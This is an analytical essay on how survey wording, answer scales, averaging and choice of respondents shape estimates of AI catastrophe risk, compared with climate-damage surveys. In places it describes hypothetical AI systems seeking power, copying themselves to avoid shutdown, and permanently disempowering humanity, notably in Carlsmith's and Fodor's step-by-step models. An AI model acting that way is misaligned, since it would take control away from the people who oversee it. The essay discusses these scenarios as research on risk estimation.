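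The first two rows allow the cleanest comparison over time because the wording stayed the same. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. Researchers' estimates barely moved in the year ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, even though they brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by thirteen years. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the median also stayed the same, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

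The tournament's four rows all have the same date, so their estimates differ because of the event and the group. AI experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. A journalist could therefore accurately report the AI experts' estimate of the danger from AI this century as either 12 percent, for catastrophe, or 3 percent, for extinction.

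LEAP's questions about catastrophe have the same threshold and final date as the tournament's. If each expert's overall estimate lies between their figures for slow and rapid progress, the overall median must lie between 2 and 10 percent. Even the top of that range is below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022. The newer panel appears no more worried about a catastrophe this century than the older group was, despite almost four years of very fast progress. But the 12 percent came from a few dozen AI specialists, while LEAP's experts include many economists and think-tank staff, so the lower figure may be due more to who was asked than to experts changing their minds.

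The AI Impacts rows can't be compared directly with the tournament's because they cover different events. An AI that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey but not as a catastrophe in the tournament. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in the tournament, but not in the AI Impacts survey if the survivors rebuilt their societies. Neither event includes the other, so the researchers' 5 percent is consistent with a higher or a lower probability of catastrophe. It isn't an estimate of extinction either, because nobody knows how much of it respondents assigned to disempowerment.

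Forecasts for the same target date are hard to compare when the surveys were run in different years. According to the Delphi study, tournament forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. LEAP's expert medians for 2030 are 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. The tournament's forecasts covered eight years and LEAP's only four and a half, so if the yearly risk were constant, LEAP's figures should have been a little over half the tournament's. This difference in survey dates hardly matters for forecasts to 2100.

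The Delphi result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Its 21.5 percent for a single risk by 2030 is more than twenty times LEAP's median for a catastrophe by the same year, even assuming rapid progress. The researchers rightly point to their much lower threshold, but LEAP's question about smaller harms suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gap. The median LEAP expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16 percent, by 2031. The Delphi figure should be lower than this, because the financial threshold is the same in both surveys but the death threshold is a million in Delphi and only fifty in LEAP's question.

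Several features of the Delphi study could have raised its estimate. Experts could count intangible harms, and perhaps losses that built up over five years, while LEAP's question covered a single event. The Delphi figure is also a mean rather than a median. On the study's five-level scale, spreading probability evenly would put 20 percent on catastrophe.

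## How wording, answer scales and averaging move AI estimates

Surveys give different estimates partly because different people answer them. To measure the effect of the questionnaire itself, researchers have to ask the same people two versions of a question or randomly assign each person one version.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher in its 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that naming loss of control as the cause, instead of AI advances in general, doubled the median from 5 to 10 percent but raised the mean by only a fifth. Few people answer such a question with 7 percent, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small share of respondents choose the next round number. The effect on the mean is small but probably real, because it is about 2.7 times its standard error and AI Impacts found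 the same pattern in 2022, with medians of 5 and 10 percent and means of 15.7 and 20.5 percent. Perhaps extinction seems likelier when the wording gives people a particular story to picture.

Adding a hundred-year limit made even less difference. It left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Researchers may expect almost all of the risk to fall within a century, which would fit their forecasts of very capable machines by the 2040s. Or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

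When the same researchers divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, they gave the worst outcome a mean of only 9.0 percent. They had to assume that such machines would exist, which should have raised the figure. Respondents may be less likely to write 60 or 80 percent for the worst outcome when they have to leave room for good ones. If they had spread their probability too evenly, the worst outcome would have received about 20 percent rather than 9.0, so a scale with categories doesn't always inflate the worst category.

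Answer bands can also suggest what a normal answer looks like. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offered seven bands, the lowest "under 5%" and the middle one 40–60 percent. An unsure respondent who chose the middle band would have reported a risk of about one half. The analysis counted every answer in the lowest band as 2.5 percent, even if the respondent thought the risk was one in a million. Since the audience was self-selected, we can't tell from its high answers how much the bands mattered.

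Some changes of wording ought to change the answer because they change the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the number of risks that experts judged more than 10 percent likely to be catastrophic fell from 18 to five when they assumed pragmatic new measures. So if a survey doesn't specify future policy, two experts with identical views can give different answers because they assume different policies.

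### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

A survey about the timing of AI progress can fix the years and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for years. In the fixed-years version, a respondent gives the chance that machines will outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, she gives the number of years until that chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, which shows the probability rising over time.

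A survey can ask for the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a given year, or for the year by which that probability will reach a given level. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two versions logically equivalent, but the researchers they surveyed in 2016 answered them differently on every prediction question. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each version to half its respondents. Those asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those asked for years.

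Someone with only a vague sense that such machines are decades off could give different estimates depending on how the question is asked. If the survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities, she may write 10, 25 and 50 percent, which puts the even chance at 40 years. If it fixes the probabilities and asks for years, she may write 5, 20 and 50, which puts the even chance at 20 years. In both cases she has chosen moderate, round numbers on the scale she was given. Grace and her colleagues found no clear guidance on which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

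The question format can affect whether people seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. It was significant among answers in the fixed-years format (p = 0.03), while answers in the other format showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86).

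The effect doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, and found no significant difference in median forecasts between the formats. But at the high end, their results look more like those of AI Impacts. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median of 70 percent by 2100, while those asked for years gave 2100 as the median date by which the probability would reach 90 percent. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

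Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes the first question as asking about machines that match a typical human in most professions. That easier standard comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey and makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. The standard AI Impacts used should take about as long to meet as automating every job.

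Wording may not explain the whole gap. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about jobs did not. Respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations one by one before giving a date for all jobs, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine.

AI Impacts didn't use the year format for extinction, so these results affect risk estimates only indirectly. If a researcher expects high-level machine intelligence in 2040, that leaves ten years in which it could cause a catastrophe by 2050, while an expected arrival in 2057 leaves none. The 17-year difference matters much less for a catastrophe by 2100.

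### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question format appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the Forecasting Research Institute. When they answered in percent, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

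Accounts of the experiment differ. AI Impacts says it was about risks from AI, but in discussions of the tournament, the 5 percent is the risk of extinction from any cause. One of those discussions gives the lower figure as 1 in 30 million. In all of these accounts, the format changed the estimate by a factor of roughly a million.

The lower figure may be no closer to the truth, or even to what the respondents believed. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the tournament's forecasts into yearly risks and found a median of about 1 in 1.6 million for natural causes other than disease. If the public was answering about every cause of extinction, the estimate it gave as odds was hundreds of times lower than the tournament's for these natural causes alone.

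Anchoring is one likely reason for the difference, since respondents saw examples of very long odds before they answered. The percentage scale also anchors answers, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99.

Rounding to whole percentages may also raise average estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that when it asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, the smallest whole percentage above zero. If everyone in a group believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, but half write 0 percent and half write 1 percent, their mean answer is 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the risk they believe in.

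Most people also have little practice with very small probabilities. A respondent who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may choose whichever number seems to express that on the scale provided, perhaps 1% when asked for a percentage and one in ten million when asked for odds. Neither answer would measure her belief, because she never had a belief that precise.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the scale and the examples changed together. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed swapping the examples. One group would answer in percent after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning, and another would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing on tails. If the examples caused the drop, the group answering in percent would now give the lower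 estimates.

A still stricter test would have the same people use both scales. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used this kind of design with 1,147 people, who answered the same questions once with probabilities and once with quantities. Their questions were about ordinary measurable quantities, though, and a format that works well for those may not work for questions about extinction.

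### Whether experts are affected

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity in the same comments, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If changing the scale lowered experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand, the change would be tiny compared with the effect on the public, but an estimate of 3 percent would become 0.003 percent.

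Experts seem to hold settled opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither the tournament's specialists nor its superforecasters very far. But someone can be firmly convinced that AI is dangerous without having settled on a probability.

Superforecasters, at least, were willing to give probabilities below 1 percent for AI extinction, and some gave figures far lower than the group's median of 0.38 percent. It is harder to be confident about AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 respondents, or 7 percent, gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some of them may have misread the question, but misreading is also a way that a change of format could affect experts'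 answers. AI Impacts suggests that seeing examples of rare events would not radically lower the answers of researchers who have thought more about AI risk, because those researchers tend to give higher numbers. This is weak evidence, since people who were already worried may have thought about the subject more.

Tournament participants also had an anchor in their background material, where one commentator counted seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 percent. These forecasts could have pulled low estimates up and high ones down. One participant, who put the risk at 22 percent, suspected that others did not want to exceed the 10 percent that the material presented as a pessimistic view. AI experts and superforecasters both had this material, so it can't explain why the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'.

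### Averaging ten answers

The researcher still has to combine many answers into one estimate. Suppose ten forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

The ten answers sum to 88.71, so their arithmetic mean is 8.9 percent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 1.5 percent.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Each probability p first becomes odds:

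odds = p / (1 − p)

For example, a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 0.0131. Dividing that by one plus itself (0.0131 / 1.0131) converts it back to a probability of 1.3 percent.

The three averages respond very differently when a single forecaster changes her mind.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
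|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million | 8.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Highest answer falls from 50% to 5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest answers and very little on how small the lowest ones are. A forecaster who says one in 100 million strongly affects the geometric mean of odds, and one who says zero makes it zero. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answers become more extreme.

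The gap is even wider in real forecasts. Grilo calculated the yearly risk of extinction from AI implied by the tournament's answers. The arithmetic mean was 0.120 percent, the median 0.0129 percent and the geometric mean of odds 0.00548 percent. If the yearly risk stayed constant until 2100, the total risk would be roughly 9, 1 and 0.4 percent respectively. He had to leave out seven forecasters, six of them superforecasters, who had answered exactly zero. He suspects they meant an extremely small risk rather than none, but any number he substituted for their zeros would have been his own guess.

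The choice of average affects the estimate much less than the choice of forecaster does. After removing answers of zero, Grilo found that the 95th-percentile answer was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile answer.

### Which average to use

The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they are equally well informed and each slightly misreads the same evidence, there is a good case for the geometric mean of odds. If one forecaster doubles the true odds and another halves them, their errors cancel out. The geometric mean also responds consistently to new evidence, doubling when a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds.

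Different ways of averaging can give very different results when forecasters of AI catastrophe are split into two camps. Suppose half believe that advanced AI will be easy to control and put the risk at 0.01 percent, while the other half believe it will be hard to control and put the risk at 20 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.5 percent, which matches neither view. The arithmetic mean gives about 10 percent, which is the risk a government faces if it can't tell which half is right. The median is unstable because one more forecaster on either side would move it to 0.01 or 20 percent.

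As in the climate surveys, the arithmetic mean is the better guide for decisions unless the high answers may be mistakes. Some answers in the AI Impacts survey were impossible, which is a reason to prefer the median for one-off questionnaires. The geometric mean of odds is hardest to justify for surveys that ask for percentages, because an answer of zero may mean anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

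### Comparison with the climate gap

At 3°C of warming, the median loss estimate in Howard and Sylvan's survey was 2.4 times the DICE model's estimate, and the mean was about four times the DICE estimate. Several of the effects of wording, answer scales and averaging on AI estimates are of similar size, but two are much larger.

| Comparison | Respondents | Higher result | Lower result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
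| Naming loss of control or only AI advances (medians) | AI researchers | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Extinction alone or the worst of several outcomes (means) | AI researchers | 16.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic mean or median, general extinction question | AI researchers | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic mean or geometric mean of odds, yearly extinction risk | Tournament forecasters | 0.120% | 0.00548% | 22 |
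| Percentages or odds with examples (medians) | College graduates | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Changing the wording of a question or the type of average can shift AI researchers' estimates by as much as economists' estimates of climate damage differ from DICE's. Switching the answer scale from percentages to odds had a much larger effect, but this was measured among the public, so applying it to experts would be a guess.

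Some of these effects raise estimates and others lower them. Naming loss of control raises them, while asking about extinction as one of several outcomes lowers the mean. Asking how likely advanced AI is by given years, instead of asking when it will reach given probabilities, produces later forecasts, which should lower the risk by any near date. The choice of average can also raise or lower the reported figure. AI Impacts and the tournament's organisers usually lead with medians, which are lower than their arithmetic means.

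The percentage scale is the most likely source of a consistent upward bias, because most AI surveys use it and people who think the risk is far below 1 percent have few natural answers on it. The scale should affect answers much less when someone thinks the risk is 10 percent. The economists Howard and Sylvan surveyed mostly avoided the problem, since losses of 5 or 10 percent of GDP are easy to express in whole numbers. Asking experts for the size of a likely loss is therefore less likely to produce exaggerated answers than asking for the probability of a very unlikely one.

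## Who is asked

Surveys with the same wording, scale and type of average can still produce very different figures because they ask different people. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), one of the earliest surveys of climate damage, contains a clear example. Nordhaus interviewed nineteen people in depth, including himself. Ten were economists, eight of whom worked mainly outside environmental economics. Four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers.

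Nordhaus described three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. Eighteen of the nineteen respondents gave a best guess of the loss of world output in each scenario, along with 10th and 90th percentiles. Their mean best guess at 3°C was 3.6 percent, the figure in Tol's list, but the median was 1.9 percent. At 6°C the mean was 6.1 percent if the warming took until 2175 and 10.4 percent if it came by 2090.

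Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, printed the individual answers along with averages for each discipline.

| Group | Best guess, 3°C by 2090 | 90th percentile, 3°C by 2090 | Best guess, 6°C by 2090 | 90th percentile, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% | 65.0% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 31.8% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 12.7% |
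| Everyone | 3.6% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 21.7% |

*Mean loss of world output in each group.*

At 3°C of warming, the natural scientists' average best guess of the damage was almost nine times that of the mostly mainstream economists. The gap was even wider when Nordhaus asked how likely a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output was. The economists from outside environmental economics gave a probability about one-thirtieth of the natural scientists' figure.

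These differences come from very few people. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two respondents, who expected losses of 21 and 5 percent at 3°C. The environmental economists' averages match those of three, who expected 16.3, 1.9 and 1.5 percent. The respondents who answered 21 and 16.3 percent both saw at least a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent or more of world output. None of the other sixteen saw more than a 10 percent chance of losing over 14 percent. Without the two who did, the whole panel's mean expected loss falls from 3.6 to 1.7 percent.

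Everyone on the panel answered the same questions, so asking for a number can't by itself make people pessimistic. The economists, who were mostly mainstream, estimated average damage of 1.5 percent at 3°C, the same as the quadratic curve Tol later fitted to the whole published literature. The DICE model of the time gave 1.33 percent. These economists may have known the published figures, but even then, being interviewed did not lead them to give higher ones.

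Respondents disagreed partly about what to count as damage. Roughgarden and Schneider found that, leaving out the most extreme answers, respondents who expected larger losses also tended to place more of the loss outside the national accounts. One economist told Nordhaus that he didn't care about ants "except for drugs", while another respondent warned that losing genetic diversity could substantially lower incomes in the tropics. An ecologist and an economist could therefore agree about how warming will affect a forest and still give very different damage estimates.

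Dropping extreme answers from such a small panel can remove a whole discipline. When Nordhaus used the survey to study uncertainty in DICE, he left out the three highest and three lowest estimates. At 3°C this lowers the mean to 1.8 percent and excludes both natural scientists. Roughgarden and Schneider, a climatologist who had been on Nordhaus's panel, kept all the answers and ran DICE a thousand times with damages drawn from them. The mean optimal carbon tax for 1995 was about $40 per tonne of carbon, compared with $5 in the original model. They attribute only about a third of the increase to the panel's higher average damage. The rest came from how the model responds to occasional very large losses, so a few pessimistic respondents had a large effect on the tax.

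### Disputes over who counts as an expert

Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, call Nordhaus's project a "survey of non-experts". Only three of the nineteen respondents specialised in climate science. Larry Summers, the economist with the weakest connection to the subject, had supervised work on development and the environment at the World Bank. Keen and colleagues also object that Nordhaus let respondents judge matters outside their own fields, and that his summary obscured the split between disciplines by stressing that most of the panel expected small losses. They add that nobody working in this tradition examined the split for the next 25 years.

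The complaint about the summary is fair, since almost nobody on the panel gave an estimate close to the 3.6 percent average. But replacing the economists with climate scientists would not have made the panel expert on Nordhaus's question, because estimating lost output requires knowledge of both climate and economics. A climatologist knows more about how 6°C of warming would change rainfall, and an economist knows more about how a country's output responds to a bad harvest.

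Keen and colleagues also overstate the split in places. They treat the factor of thirty as a difference in expected damage, although the best guesses differ by a factor of nine. They also infer that the three respondents who expected losses above 3 percent were the three climate scientists. But one of those scientists did not answer, and the estimate of 16.3 percent seems to have come from an environmental economist.

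In Pindyck's much larger survey, climate scientists and economists differed by only two percentage points on the most likely loss. In Howard and Sylvan's 2021 survey, environmental economists differed by more than that from economists who had published in the top general journals.

Twenty years of research may also have made economists more worried about climate damage. Howard and Sylvan's 2015 survey for the Institute for Policy Integrity asked about a scenario close to Nordhaus's first one, 3°C of warming by 2090. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* reports that the economists expected far larger losses than respondents to older surveys. Their median estimate was 5 percent, more than twice that of Nordhaus's panel, even though the panel had included natural scientists. But most of Nordhaus's economists were not climate specialists,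 while all of the institute's respondents had written on the subject, so the change may come partly from asking a different sort of economist.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups often agreed about AI developments in the near future. Different views of how fast the technology was improving therefore can't easily explain the gap.

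Recruitment may explain some of the difference. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk very seriously. The experts may have learned about the risk through the movement, or joined it because they were already worried.

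Another possible explanation is that the participants never properly engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many were new to the case for AI extinction and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this idea in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people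 alive or almost no world economy.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Debate explains only part of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public having begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

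Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the remaining gap. The final medians differed by a factor of more than 160, but this is weak evidence of how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general, because the researchers had recruited people who disagreed strongly.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, who began 22.7 percentage points apart, by only 1.2 points on average.

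Even a good test can have little effect on the gap between estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some warning sign. If the sign doesn't appear, she lowers her estimate to 0.4 percent. If it does, she raises her estimate to 3.4 percent, which is more than triple her original figure but still far below that of someone who puts the risk at 20 percent.

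More of the disagreement seems to be about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned gave 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added milder disasters, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, the median probabilities were 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics.

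A longer period and a broader definition both raised the sceptics' figure, and the survey can't show exactly how much each contributed. If their 30 percent were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 percent would fall before 2100. That is about twenty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then, so including milder disasters probably raised the figure a great deal.

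The two camps also started from different comparisons. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments that depend on a long chain of steps. Concerned participants pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there. Learning more about current AI systems could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which part of history is the better guide.

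### Familiarity with AI safety ideas

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts who worry less about AI know less about the arguments. He asked AI researchers and engineers how well they knew several ideas from machine learning and AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses.

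Many respondents knew little about AI safety. One third had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or knew it only by name. Sixty-three percent knew as little about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. They tended to see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the most concerned expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own.

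Field's safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risk of catastrophe is overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But most of these researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. Their average for each of the nine statements is a multiple of one seventh, so the group probably had only seven members.

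The link between familiarity and concern could run in either direction. Someone who learns about instrumental convergence may become worried, and someone already worried is more likely to read the papers that use the term. A researcher might also have thought hard about the dangers of AI without learning the vocabulary of the AI safety community.

AI Impacts found less evidence of a link in its much larger survey, where researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the whole sample. Field's respondents rated statements instead of giving probabilities, so his results can't show by how many percentage points risk estimates differ with familiarity. Overall, 77 percent of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

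### When superforecasters are more worried than experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent to an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters are therefore not simply more optimistic about AI, since that would lead them to give lower figures for every kind of harm.

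Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035.

The size of the event probably explains much of the reversal. Accidents that kill 50 people are common, so a forecaster who starts from past events and assumes that AI will soon run much of the world's infrastructure will give a high probability. Starting from past events gives a very low probability for human extinction, which has never happened. The same method can therefore make a superforecaster more pessimistic than an expert about a small disaster and far more optimistic about a huge one. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.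 On that view, a high probability of the smaller event is a reason to lower the estimate for the larger one.

The comparison with 2022 is imperfect, because the 2026 experts are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists and the institute's account of the survey gives only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe. The gap is also modest, at eight percentage points. Still, the reversal means that these groups can't simply be ranked by pessimism. Members of the public gave the lowest figure here, but the college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament put the probability of human extinction at 5 percent when they answered in percentages.

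### Selection and incentives

People choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed researchers consider a career in AI safety, and 900 of them put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent while the other 100 put it at 20 percent. If one in a hundred of the less worried and half of the more worried enter the field, it will have nine members who say 1 percent and fifty who say 20. A survey of the field would then have a median of 20 percent, compared with 1 percent for the original thousand, even though nobody had learned anything new or exaggerated.

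Selection can also lower estimates. A talented forecaster who comes to think AI will probably kill everyone may leave forecasting to work on preventing that, which would make the remaining forecasters more sceptical on average. An engineer with the same fear may refuse a job at an AI company, so a survey of the company's staff would miss her.

Selection happens again when the invited experts decide whether to respond. Field's response rate was about 10 percent, and the rates for AI Impacts and Howard and Sylvan were only slightly higher. Rates this low are consistent with almost any distribution of views among the people invited. In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Among everyone he emailed, the share could be anywhere from less than 10 percent, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to nearly 98 percent, if they all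 agreed.

Howard and Sylvan compared early and late replies, and AI Impacts did a calculation for people who dropped out. Both checks are only partly reassuring because neither covers people who never replied. A researcher could learn more by choosing a few dozen of these people at random and pursuing them with phone calls and larger payments until most had answered.

Some people decline to answer because they reject the question. One of the three climate scientists on Nordhaus's panel refused to estimate economic losses from a global average temperature, which he considered an extremely poor description of the climate. "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates", he told Nordhaus. His refusal doesn't show whether he expected large or small losses. An answer of zero would have lowered the natural scientists' mean at 3°C from 13 percent to 8.7, while matching the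 highest answer would have raised it to 15.7. Without such people, a survey includes only those who feel able to give a number, and they may be overconfident in either direction.

Critics of AI safety researchers often add that the researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. Almost any group with a stake in the answer is open to the same charge, including AI companies, which have an interest in making the risk look small. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, as a commercial motive would predict. But only about fourteen respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who think AI is safe may also be more willing to work in industry.

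Social pressure is harder to dismiss. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants in both camps expected to change their own estimates if their peers changed theirs. This may be conformity, or a sensible assumption that trusted colleagues have seen new evidence. Either way, estimates from experts in the same circle aren't independent.

Researchers would have to question people before they specialise and again some years later to separate what experts have learned from what they believed when they entered the field. The 2023 project is a partial substitute. It exposed the sceptics to eighty hours of the other side's arguments, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance of the arguments can't have been the main reason for their low figures. It's less clear whether the same would hold for the many AI researchers who have never heard the arguments and have no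 settled opinion.

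## AI risk estimates made without a survey

To look for a gap like the one in climate economics, we need AI risk estimates that don't come from asking people for a number. Analysts have broken the risk into steps, counted past disasters, studied bond prices, modelled particular kinds of attack and recorded incidents. Economists who run a regression choose the equation, but they start from observed incomes and temperatures. The AI methods vary in how much they rely on observation rather than judgement.

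### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

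| Step | Probability, given earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
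| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every number in the middle column is Carlsmith's own judgement. He based the first on expert opinion and earlier investigations of AI progress, and the rest on argument. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

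In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Even if faster AI progress made the first two steps certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to only 9.9 percent. So he must also have become more worried about the later steps, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

James Fodor used a similar breakdown to estimate a risk of 0.05 percent by about 2120, a hundredth of Carlsmith's first estimate over a period fifty years longer. He was criticising the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Fodor gave a 50 percent chance that AI will outperform people at essentially everything. He then gave 10 percent to each of three further steps: the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and it either causes extinction or keeps control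 permanently. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent.

Fodor gave reasons for thinking each step unlikely, arguing that dictators rose through loyalty and political skill more than intelligence and that an AI need not pursue any goal to the limit. But the 10 percent was just his translation of the word "unlikely". If he had used 20 percent, the result would have been 0.4 percent, eight times as high. He also treated the steps as roughly independent, although an AI with a strong reason to seize power is more likely to get it. Fodor warned against taking the numbers very seriously.

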